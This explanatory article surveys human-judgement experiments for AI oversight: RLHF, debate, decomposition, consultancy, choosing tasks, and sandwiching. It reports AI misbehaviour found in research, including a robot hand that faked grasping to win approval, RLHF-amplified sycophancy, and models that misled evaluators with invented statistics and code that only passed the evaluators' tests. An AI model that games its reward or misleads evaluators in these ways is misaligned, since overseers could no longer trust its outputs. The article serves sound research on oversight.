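# Human judgement experiments for AI oversight: testing direct questions, debate, decomposition and other ways of asking

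## What is a human judgement experiment for AI oversight?

A human judgement experiment for AI oversight studies how well people can tell correct AI output from incorrect output, and how much this depends on how they are asked. A participant, called the judge, gives a verdict on a question that would be hard to settle alone, such as which of two answers about an unfamiliar branch of science is right. The experimenters already know the correct answer. They fix a procedure for getting the verdict, called an elicitation scheme (or scheme), and count how often judges are right. The scheme may be a plain question, or it may include arguments from one or more advisers.

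The experiments matter because AI developers rely on human judgements to train and audit their systems. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say these judgements are critical at every stage of the training that shapes a modern system's behaviour, from curating the data to auditing the system afterwards. They describe the psychology of those judgements as "strikingly under-examined".

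### How verdicts enter training

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for the results, and shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a task like scrambling an egg has no built-in score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people supply the reward indirectly, by choosing between examples of the program's behaviour.

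The method is a loop. The program in training, called the agent, acts in a simulated world, and the software picks out pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person watches each pair and marks the better clip, marks the two as equal, or declines to compare them. A second program, the reward predictor, adjusts its scores for clips to match the person's choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains on those scores as its reward. As its behaviour changes, the software sends new clips to the person.

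The predictor is needed because people are too slow to judge everything the agent does. Christiano and colleagues obtained human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the predictor estimated what a person would have said about the rest. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes the same work, reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 individual choices. These took less than an hour of one person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice.

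The guess has a definite mathematical form. If the predictor gives clip A the score r(A) and clip B the score r(B), it puts the chance that a person prefers A at

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess. The expected result depends only on the difference between two scores, and a larger difference makes it more lopsided. Fitting the model means estimating the scores from the observed choices. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, the fitted difference is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

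Developers train language models in much the same way, using written responses to a prompt instead of video clips. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How an error in the verdicts becomes an error in the system

Nothing in this loop checks whether the person was right. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random mistakes by assuming that a person answers at random one time in ten. Such mistakes do little harm because, over many comparisons, they don't consistently favour any one kind of behaviour. But when many people make the same mistake, the predictor cannot distinguish it from a preference, because it is trained only on their choices. It then gives higher scores to the behaviour they mistakenly chose, and the agent learns to produce that behaviour.

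In an early case described by OpenAI, a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators could not judge depth from the picture, so they approved. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to estimate. This improved the system by improving the conditions under which people judged it, and the schemes compared in later sections are more ambitious attempts to do the same.

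Training can also enlarge a small error. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this effect for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β × reward), where β is how strongly training favours high reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In an invented example, a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. Raters prefer the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons, which gives it the 0.41 advantage computed above. If all agreeing responses earn one score and all correcting responses another, a β of 5 raises the odds of agreement from 1 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1, so the trained model agrees roughly 88% of the time.

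Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion to each, and generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the best-scored response from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. This result directly supports the claim that a biased reward produces biased behaviour. For the earlier step, from biased raters to a biased reward, the paper gives a proof under stated assumptions and relies on earlier findings that raters prefer responses that match a user's views.

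A failure in a deployed product fits this picture. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable responses. The company blamed several changes in combination, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it.

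### The schemes and the terms

A more careful person could have caught these mistakes, but care stops being enough as AI systems take on harder work. Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. In a 2018 talk, given while OpenAI was developing some of these methods, Amanda Askell asked her audience to imagine judging whether a large set of industrial robots was doing a good job overall. She did not think she could. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe the problem as one of amplifying a weak or sparse human signal until it is strong enough to supervise a stronger agent.

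The schemes differ in what they show the judge, and one example can illustrate them all. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, imagine an assistant that helps a person choose between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali.

A **direct question**, such as "Alaska or Bali?", asks the judge for a verdict on an answer or a pair of answers, with no argument or other help. The training loop described above uses direct questions. They work when the judge knows enough and thinks clearly enough. The next section covers cases where the judge does not.

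In a **debate**, two debaters argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, one side objects that Bali is out because the passport will not arrive in time, and the other replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had never thought about passports can now decide. One debater's win is the other's loss, and the hope behind the scheme is that the most convincing play in such a game consists of true and useful statements. (*Debate* has a second meaning in AI research, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) takes care to set apart: several models discuss a question among themselves and then vote. That method has no judge and is not the subject here.)

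**Decomposition** splits a question into smaller ones, has people judge each separately, and combines the results. For example, the choice of a holiday might be split into whether the passport will come in time and how warm Alaska is in January. Each of these is easier to check than the overall choice, and different people can answer different ones. The research organisation Ought had teams of people do this in a project called Factored Cognition, and the method also goes by that name.

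A **critique** is a written list of claimed flaws in an answer, which the judge reads alongside the answer. A critique of a proposed trip to Bali might point out that it requires a passport and a long flight. The judge has to decide whether the flaws are real and whether they matter, without anyone defending the answer.

In **consultancy**, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, and the judge may ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who simply believes the adviser will be right half the time, which is no better than guessing when there are two possible answers. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, so how often it is right depends on how competent and honest it is.

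In any scheme, the judge is whoever gives the verdict. Many recent studies use a language model as the judge in place of a person. The ground truth is the correct answer, which the experimenters know independently of the scheme being tested. Many experiments also ask judges how confident they are, often on a scale from 0 to 100. This lets the experimenters check calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence on a hundred questions gets about eighty of them right. Calibration is useful because a supervisor who knows when a verdict is unreliable can hold off acting on it.

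### The 2019 proposal

Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way of training AI systems. The results depend on the judge. Debate can lead judges to conclusions they would not have reached alone if they follow arguments well and drop a bias once somebody points it out. But if judges enjoy hearing their prejudices confirmed, they will reward debaters for confirming them, and training will produce debaters who are expert at it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses, and that there may be a threshold of ability above which it helps and below which it harms. They did not know whether people are above or below that threshold.

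Neither reasoning alone nor the machine learning of 2019 could settle that. Language models could not yet conduct a debate in ordinary language, so researchers had tried the idea only on toy tasks. But the difficulties on the human side might well appear only when people naturally discuss a question they care about. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short notice that accompanied the article, mentions that such discussion can be delicate. For example, people's ratings of how wrong an action is can shift just because the question includes the word "morally".

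In the online journal *Distill*, Irving and Askell proposed running the experiment without AI, with two people as the debaters and a third as the judge. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in the study of human-computer interaction, where a hidden person plays the part of the machine, except that here nobody hides the substitution. This is purely a social science experiment, which requires participants, questions and careful design but no machine learning, so they wrote the article as an appeal to social scientists. The experiment also requires ground truth, which is awkward because debate is intended for questions with no other source of truth. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, then working up to harder material.

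Irving and Askell stated the central question as follows: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The question is about the winning strategy because results can depend on how skilled the debaters are. Suppose that an experimenter recruits debaters at random, tells one of each pair to lie, and finds that the honest side usually wins. This might show that judges can recognise the truth, or only that most people are poor liars. Irving and Askell had met this problem in a prototype where two players argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see almost none of it. The honest player won most of the time in informal play. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each side fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because a person cannot invent details as fast as an opponent can describe real ones. An AI system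 might be able to. Since training favours whatever wins, the judge will eventually face debaters that lie as well as is useful for winning, and the judge's accuracy matters most against those debaters.

Experimenters can let debaters practise against each other and keep those who win most, but they can never be certain that no better liar exists. Bad results from these experiments are therefore easier to trust than good ones. If an amateur liar beats the judge, a practised one is unlikely to do worse, but a judge who sees through amateurs might still be fooled by a better liar. Irving and Askell likewise worried most that a scheme would pass the experiments but not actually work.

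Most studies now use capable language models as the debaters, with people or other models as judges. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were people in some experiments and other language models in the rest. AI judges are attractive because researchers can collect many more decisions from them. This study collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. But an experiment with AI judges gives only indirect evidence about human judgement, and further experiments are needed to establish how well AI judges stand in for people.

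Debaters in experiments with current models may still be poor liars. Developers fine-tune these models to be truthful, and Carro and colleagues expected that two such debaters might drift towards the same position and simply word it differently. They therefore required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning consistent with its assigned side. They also did not train the model to win debates, so their judges faced an articulate debater instructed to defend a falsehood, which is still quite different from facing one that training has rewarded for getting falsehoods believed.

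## What does a direct question leave out?

A direct question gets only the judgement a person can reach from what they already have in mind. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell contrast "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" They suspect that answers to the first question are less accurate because it ignores the reasoning behind the preference.

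An adviser can use the argument S to give the judge a missing fact, such as how long a passport takes to arrive, or a reason the judge hadn't thought of but would accept. The adviser can also warn the judge of a bias, or explain what people in a community expect of one another when the right answer depends on that. But S may be false or unfair, so this way of asking also gives an adviser a chance to mislead the judge.

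### Four ways a direct answer goes wrong

Irving and Askell list four reasons why people may answer a direct question wrongly even though a right answer exists.

People answer direct questions mostly by fast, intuitive judgement, which psychologists call Type 1 thinking. Irving and Askell would like slow deliberation, or Type 2 thinking, to contribute as well. Fast judgement lets in errors of reasoning and ethical biases, such as favouring one's own group. They cite an experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving each a name that sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. An employer reading a résumé is in effect answering the direct question "Should we call this person back?" Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate, since an argument that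 openly relied on the name might strike at least some judges as racist. They proposed this as an experiment and reported no results.

The judge may also lack knowledge of the subject. A person may need to know both medicine and law to judge whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, and some questions require expertise in more fields than anyone has mastered. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a more routine example in which a model writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

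Even a judge with all the facts may be unable to work through them. A person can see the whole chessboard but cannot calculate far enough ahead to say which move is best. Irving and Askell give the practical example of designing the best transit system for a city.

The last reason is that the correct answer may depend on a community. Irving and Askell's example is the trust game, an experiment in which one player, the investor, sends money to another, the trustee. The experimenters triple the money, so an investor who sends 4 units gives the trustee 12, and the trustee decides how much to send back. The rules don't specify how much the trustee should return, but in some communities the right thing may be to return at least half. Irving and Askell point out that an outsider could learn this by asking earlier players "how much should the trustee return?", but not by asking "how much do most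 trustees return?" Suppose nearly everyone in a group thinks 6 units is fair, but most trustees send back 4. An AI system trained on answers to the second question would learn to return 4 units, which the group itself thinks is wrong.

*Deviant or Wrong?* (Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao, 2018), which Irving and Askell cite, shows that people also react differently to information about what others do and information about what others think is right. The experimenters had 418 people play a trust game. They told some players that most participants in a previous survey said the trustee should return at least half, and told others that most trustees had done so. Both statements were true, and neither changed behaviour much by itself. When the experimenters added a small fine for returning less than half, the message about what trustees should do raised returns, but only when returning half was cheap.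 The message about what trustees had done did not raise returns, and when returning half was expensive, it made trustees less likely to comply. The experiment shows that a question about what people do cannot simply replace a question about what they should do. It doesn't test which question is better at finding the correct answer, because it measured how people act on norms.

Voudouris and colleagues, including Irving, recently listed five bottlenecks in human supervision that overlap heavily with these four. The five include biased judgement and limited expertise. One addition is people's limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise.

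### Alaska or Bali, move by move

A choice between trips to Alaska and Bali shows how a verdict can change as the judge gets more context. Irving and Askell imagine a judge who has some intuitions about the two places but knows little about the practicalities of either trip. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. If the judge can already decide reliably, the exchange can end there, and it amounts to a direct question.

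Suppose the debate continues with the exchange about the passport. Red's objection makes Alaska look like the better choice, and Blue's reply about the expedited service makes Bali look better again. Red has no answer and loses. A judge who had stopped after Red's objection would have chosen Alaska, and might have chosen better without hearing any arguments, so a little context from one side can be worse than none.

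In another version, Red and Blue argue about the weather. Red objects that Bali is far too hot, and the judge leans towards Alaska. Blue points out that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, and the judge switches to Bali. Red replies that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and the judge switches back. Blue then observes that it is January, and the judge settles on Bali. The judge knew the month and presumably knew which discomfort they preferred, but had not connected either fact with the choice. A direct question can therefore miss things the judge already knows.

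Irving and Askell sketch many more objections and replies, about jet lag, the cost of the flight and a business call at an awkward hour. They argue that the judge doesn't need to hear them all. Red wants to win, so if another objection would have defeated Bali, a skilled Red would have raised it instead of the passport. Red's loss in one debate is therefore evidence that Bali would also have won the other possible debates. This inference depends on the debaters being able to predict which arguments will succeed. If they predict badly, the judge may never hear the argument that would have changed the decision.

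### The answer a person would give with nothing missing

If each new argument can overturn the verdict, we need a standard for which verdict is correct. Irving and Askell define the right answer as the one a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and help recognising and avoiding their own biases. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers more often use for the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together.

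Nobody can put a question to a person in that condition, so a scheme such as debate is at best an approximation. Irving and Askell expect that people and cultures would still disagree about some actions even under ideal conditions. In such cases, they would have an AI system choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, ask for more human deliberation, or hold off.

In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, the economist Robert Sugden (2015) objects to a very similar ideal in his own field, the proposal that policy should follow the choices people would make if they were free of error. His main example is the work of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. On this view, he argues, a human being is a perfectly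 rational agent inside "an error-prone psychological shell", and the task is to find out what that agent wants. Sugden thinks psychology gives no reason to believe in any such agent.

Researchers asked people to choose a snack for delivery a week later, and people who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick something filling and unhealthy. Sugden explains this as an effect of attention, though it looks like an error because being hungry now has no bearing on how hungry they will be next week. To choose between a chocolate bar and an apple, a person has to weigh energy, taste, refreshment and health, and hunger draws attention to energy and taste. The same mechanism of attention operates when the person is not hungry. To recover a "true" preference, an observer would have to know how much attention each quality deserves, and there is no neutral amount. Giving every quality equal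 attention doesn't help, because somebody must first decide whether health and slimness are one quality or two. Correct reasoning might therefore leave the choice open, so even the idealised person's answer could vary with the circumstances.

This is a problem for debate because arguments also direct attention. If Sugden is right, an argument about jet lag may partly create the judge's preference for Alaska, and there may be no fact about which holiday the judge "really" wanted. The objection is much weaker for factual questions, because whether a program crashes doesn't depend on what the judge is attending to. Experiments can therefore use factual questions without resolving the dispute, although we then learn less from them about questions of value.

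Irving and Askell accept part of the criticism. They quote Sugden and warn that reflective equilibrium may break down when applied to real human judgement. They reply that debate does not require people to have consistent values, because it makes sense to try to convince a judge who relies on intuition and emotion. This is a reason to use debate, but it leaves open what a correct verdict would be when the judge has no stable preference.

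### What unaided verdicts reward

For factual questions, experimenters can measure how often direct verdicts are wrong and what models learn from them. In the best-known attempt, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training a model for human approval makes it better at a task or only better at winning approval.

The team trained small models on two tasks. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem. For reading, they tried one reward learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest available tests, because evaluators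 in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the models' output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten to judge each program. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or run the program on their own tests.

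| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

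Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The trained models' errors were also harder to catch, as the last column shows by comparing the two versions on questions both got wrong. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because evaluators used the full three minutes for the passages and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained model. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason for agreeing. In another, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was so clear that evaluators could easily find the mistake.

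In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code Wen and colleagues had used, re-ran part of the training, and found serious problems with how the models were trained. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passages. The model in training could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one, so persuasive wording was the main thing left to learn. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

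The critics corrected only one of the three set-ups, the one with the Chatbot Arena reward, and did not repeat the human evaluations. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text. However, when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore explain some of the difference. In programming, the software also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there. The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team, which defended the cuts as common practice where computing power is short. The team said it withheld the passage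 from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to check long documents.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models, although Chandna and colleagues agree that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. It does not cast doubt on the evaluators' errors, because they judged the answers they saw, however the model had learned to write them. Even before this training, they were wrong on about four in ten of the reading questions, compared with five in ten if they had guessed. They had the passage and could read it, but they mostly lacked time, so the result is a good example of limited capacity.

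Direct verdicts may also reward agreement with the user. *PARROT* (2025), a paper on testing models for sycophancy, reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons between answers and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raised an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%. Models can be far more agreeable than that small preference would suggest. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a study by Wang and colleagues in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. The study does not show that human ratings caused this behaviour.

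Newer evidence suggests that human ratings are a weaker and less uniform cause of sycophancy than many researchers assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between responses. They used a language model to score how far each response agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 10.6 points in a collection from Anthropic and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement appeared in cases where the user was right, and so agreeing was the better answer.

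The collections differed most where the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the way of asking may be part of the reason. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may choose whichever response they like, whereas a Community Alignment rater may be thinking more about values. But the collections also differ in their conversations and participants, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the question. Even raters who reward agreement only when it is deserved may train a model to agree in general, if most of the claims in its training data are true.

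### When a direct question is enough

Direct questions are still useful in some cases. Irving and Askell hold that debate can produce interesting results only when the debaters know more than the judge, and that otherwise "asking direct questions is enough". Debaters who know no more than the judge can't supply the missing context, so their arguments only add time and a chance to mislead. A direct question suits the simulated backflip because a person who watches two short clips can see which one looks more like a backflip.

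"Knowing more" has to include more than expertise, which makes the condition stricter. In the argument about the weather, Blue won by mentioning the month. An adviser also knows more than the judge if they notice that the judge has overlooked something or is favouring a candidate because of a name. A direct question is therefore safest when the judge can see everything that matters, has time to consider it, and has no bias that another person could point out. The evaluators of the simulated robot hand lacked only a sense of depth, and once the added lines supplied it, a direct question worked well enough without a debate.

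## How is a task chosen so that a true conclusion can be recognised?

Debate and the other indirect schemes are meant for questions with no other source of truth. Irving and Askell note that if there were one, developers would train their models on it directly. Experiments therefore have to use substitute questions that the experimenters can answer but the judge can't.

Irving and Askell expected good questions of this kind to be hard to find. They compared the task with the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals. Much of the difficulty in that project was collecting many good forecasting questions.

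### Nine criteria

Irving and Askell list nine properties they want in a task, though they treat the eighth as optional and the ninth as an ideal.

1. The experimenters know the true answer by some route other than the debate. Otherwise they can't score the judge.
2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't know the true one beforehand. If the truth is obvious, the honest side wins however poor the judge is.
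3. The debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise a direct question would do.
4. A complete argument for the true answer is too long for the debate. A debater who could simply write out a proof could ignore the opponent, and the experiment would no longer test debate.
5. The judge can check some facts, either by looking them up or by recognising them as true. Two people who saw a coin land can argue about it for ever in front of a judge who did not, and nothing they say will help.
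6. Liars have no "tells", such as a tone of voice, a shifting gaze or a pause to make something up. An AI system may have none of these, so an honest victory that depends on them won't carry over.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically significant result, possibly across many variants of the scheme.
8. The task brings out a known bias, so that the experiment can show whether debate corrects the bias or amplifies it.
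9. The task resembles the work people will want AI systems to do, in science, mathematics or ethics, for example.

### Where the criteria conflict

Irving and Askell doubted that a single experiment could satisfy the whole list. The task must be easy enough to have a known answer but hard enough for a false answer to be plausible, which leaves a narrow range of questions. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), for example, met both requirements by using detective stories. The story's author supplies the culprit, and the false answer is the innocent suspect whom readers most suspected.

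It is harder to find tasks that both provoke bias and have a known answer. Carro and colleagues point out that people hold their strongest beliefs on subjects such as polarised politics, where there is often no objective answer to score them against. They settled for little-known science, on which most people's beliefs are weak. Sometimes it is enough to know part of the answer. In the résumé experiment described earlier, nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that an applicant's name shouldn't decide who gets one.

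Psychologists have many questions about gambles that reliably bring out biases in reasoning about probability, but these have trouble meeting a different criterion. Irving and Askell give the example of choosing between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = $2.20 on average. If the right answer is the one with the higher average, that calculation is the whole argument, and a lying debater has almost nothing to argue.

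Realistic tasks usually need expert debaters, who are scarce and expensive. They may also debate badly, because few experts outside law, politics and philosophy have any training in building a misleading but consistent story. This brings back the problem of poor liars. Irving and Askell suggest covering the criteria with several experiments, starting with artificial tasks and moving towards realistic ones. They concede that this takes longer and could miss effects that appear only when several of the properties occur together.

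### A cat, a dog and one pixel

The first prototype used an artificial task. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge could not see. One debater argued for the true animal and the other lied. They could say anything and draw rectangles on the image to show what they meant, but the judge saw the rectangles without the image. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate that could not be a lie.

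In their example, Red says the picture shows a dog and marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks part of the same ear and calls it the pointed ear of a cat. Red objects that the cat's head would then have to be where there is only brick, and Blue answers that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red points out that there would then be an edge where the bricks begin, but the whole rectangle is one colour. Blue resigns. Each lie commits the liar to a claim about a smaller area, until one pixel can settle the disagreement.

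This game does well on most of the criteria. The debaters know the answer, almost anything is plausible to a judge who sees only a pixel or two, and a full argument would have to list a huge number of pixels and how they relate. Any collection of photographs can supply more questions. But the game is unrealistic, is unrelated to any known bias, and gives judges many clues about who is lying. The fifteen-second trick described earlier exposes one such clue. A written transcript would hide pauses and tone of voice, but a liar's short, vague list of details would look just as suspicious. Irving and Askell therefore didn't trust the honest side's frequent wins and chose not to run a full version.

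### Two debates between experts

They also tried a more realistic version, with experts in theoretical computer science as debaters and laypeople as judges. One debate asked whether two classes of problem, PP and BPP, are probably equal. Both contain yes-or-no problems that a computer can tackle quickly using random choices. For BPP, the program must be right comfortably more than half the time, such as two times in three, while for PP any margin above half is enough. The debaters could cite a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not a page that answered the question.

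To minimise tells, the debaters wrote the transcript with very little contact with a layperson, and the experimenters then showed it to several others. But even the layperson who had been present had already mistaken the liar for the honest debater, having misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have cleared this up but didn't know about it, because the precaution against tells had also removed the layperson's only way of revealing the confusion. The wrong verdict is therefore poor evidence that the lie was persuasive.

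In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and other people saw the finished transcript afterwards. The question was how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, that is, decide whether a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates has any setting of its inputs that makes the output true. The liar claimed that a circuit with N inputs takes roughly N² steps, or 10,000 steps for 100 inputs. The honest debater said the time almost certainly grows exponentially, so large circuits would take too long to solve. The rules let each debater quote one sentence of Wikipedia truthfully and lie about everything else.

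The debate was decided by a fact that a layperson could check. A quantum state assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible configuration of the machine, and the probability of finding that configuration is the square of its amplitude. The liar described an algorithm that took a little from one amplitude at each step and added the same amount to another. The honest debater used the one quotation to establish that the probabilities must sum to one. The liar's algorithm would violate this rule. For example, amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 have squares that sum to 1, but moving 0.1 from the larger to the smaller makes both 0.7, and the squares then sum to 0.98.

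All the judges identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell offer the transcript only as an illustration, and it has clear weaknesses as evidence. Nobody has proved how hard the problem is for a quantum computer, so the "correct" answer was the one both debaters privately believed. The judge's questions also reintroduced the risk that tells would reveal who was honest. Such debates are also slow to produce. An earlier one, in which the debaters could take back moves to get the best possible transcript, took many hours.

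### Ways of creating a knowledge gap

The debaters in these prototypes knew more than the judge because they could see a picture or had studied a subject. Later experimenters have created this gap in knowledge in several ways, and each resembles a different part of the real problem of overseeing AI.

The easiest way is to hide a text from the judge. The debaters read an article or story, while the judge sees only the question and the passages they quote, which software checks against the original. Many studies use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The judge is like a manager who must approve a conclusion that an AI system drew from thousands of documents the manager will never open. The answers are reliable, and experimenters can measure the full effect of hiding the text by showing it to another judge. But a judge who had the text would understand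 it, so no debater has to explain something that is beyond the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this limit on the judge artificial and expect future systems to surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well as in access to information. In their experiments, debate beat direct questions on tasks with a hidden text but gave mixed results on tasks without one.

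Experimenters can instead ask laypeople about expert subjects, as Carro and colleagues did with their little-known scientific topics. The judge is then like an official who has to decide whether to trust an AI system's advice about a technology they have never studied. The judge's ignorance is real, but experimenters don't control it, so they have to measure it. Carro and colleagues asked people for a verdict before the debate, and 48.49% of these first answers were correct, about what guessing would give. Their questions were unfamiliar but simple in structure, so a judge needed the right facts more than an ability to follow long reasoning. The answers came from sources such as NASA, and experts in each field did not check them. Some studies use judges who don't know the subject and also withhold sources from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example,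 judges assessed claims about COVID-19 without access to the scientific articles, which the debaters could cite.

A time limit turns a capable judge into a weak one. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes to assess an answer about a long passage, which put them in the already common position of a reviewer with too much AI output to check in the time available. More time would solve that reviewer's problem, but an extra hour will not let most people follow a proof in a branch of mathematics they have never studied. A time limit also affects people very unequally, because some read much faster than others.

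The last approach is to pair a stronger model with a weaker judge, usually another model. The judge can see the whole problem and still be unable to solve it, which most closely matches the situation that worries researchers. Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. They used two versions of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In one, only the debaters have an article that explains the answer. In the other, nobody has an article, so the debaters' advantage over the judge comes from ability alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also describes a test where the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer.

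This approach usually replaces the person with a weak model, which may not make the mistakes a person would. The difference in knowledge between the models is also hard to measure, because benchmark scores can show that one model is better in general but not that it knows more about the question at hand. Carro and colleagues measured how well their judges did before each debate, but they did not report how often the debating model could answer the questions correctly on its own. They argue that accuracy isn't the only ability that counts, since a debater assigned the false side must argue against what it knows. That is true, but without those figures readers must take it partly on trust that the debaters knew more than the judges.

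### Sandwiching

A knowledge gap makes a test possible, but experimenters also need to measure how much of the gap a scheme closes. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She suggested choosing tasks where a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, then helping the less capable group to reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. Her example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which had been trained on a vast amount of medical writing but by default tended to answer questions about illness like a random internet user. People without medical training might try to get sound advice out of the model, and doctors would mark the result. In reply to a comment, Cotra endorsed the rule that the experts should take no part in the training and supply no data for it, since the non-experts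 are practising for a time when no human expert is good enough to help.

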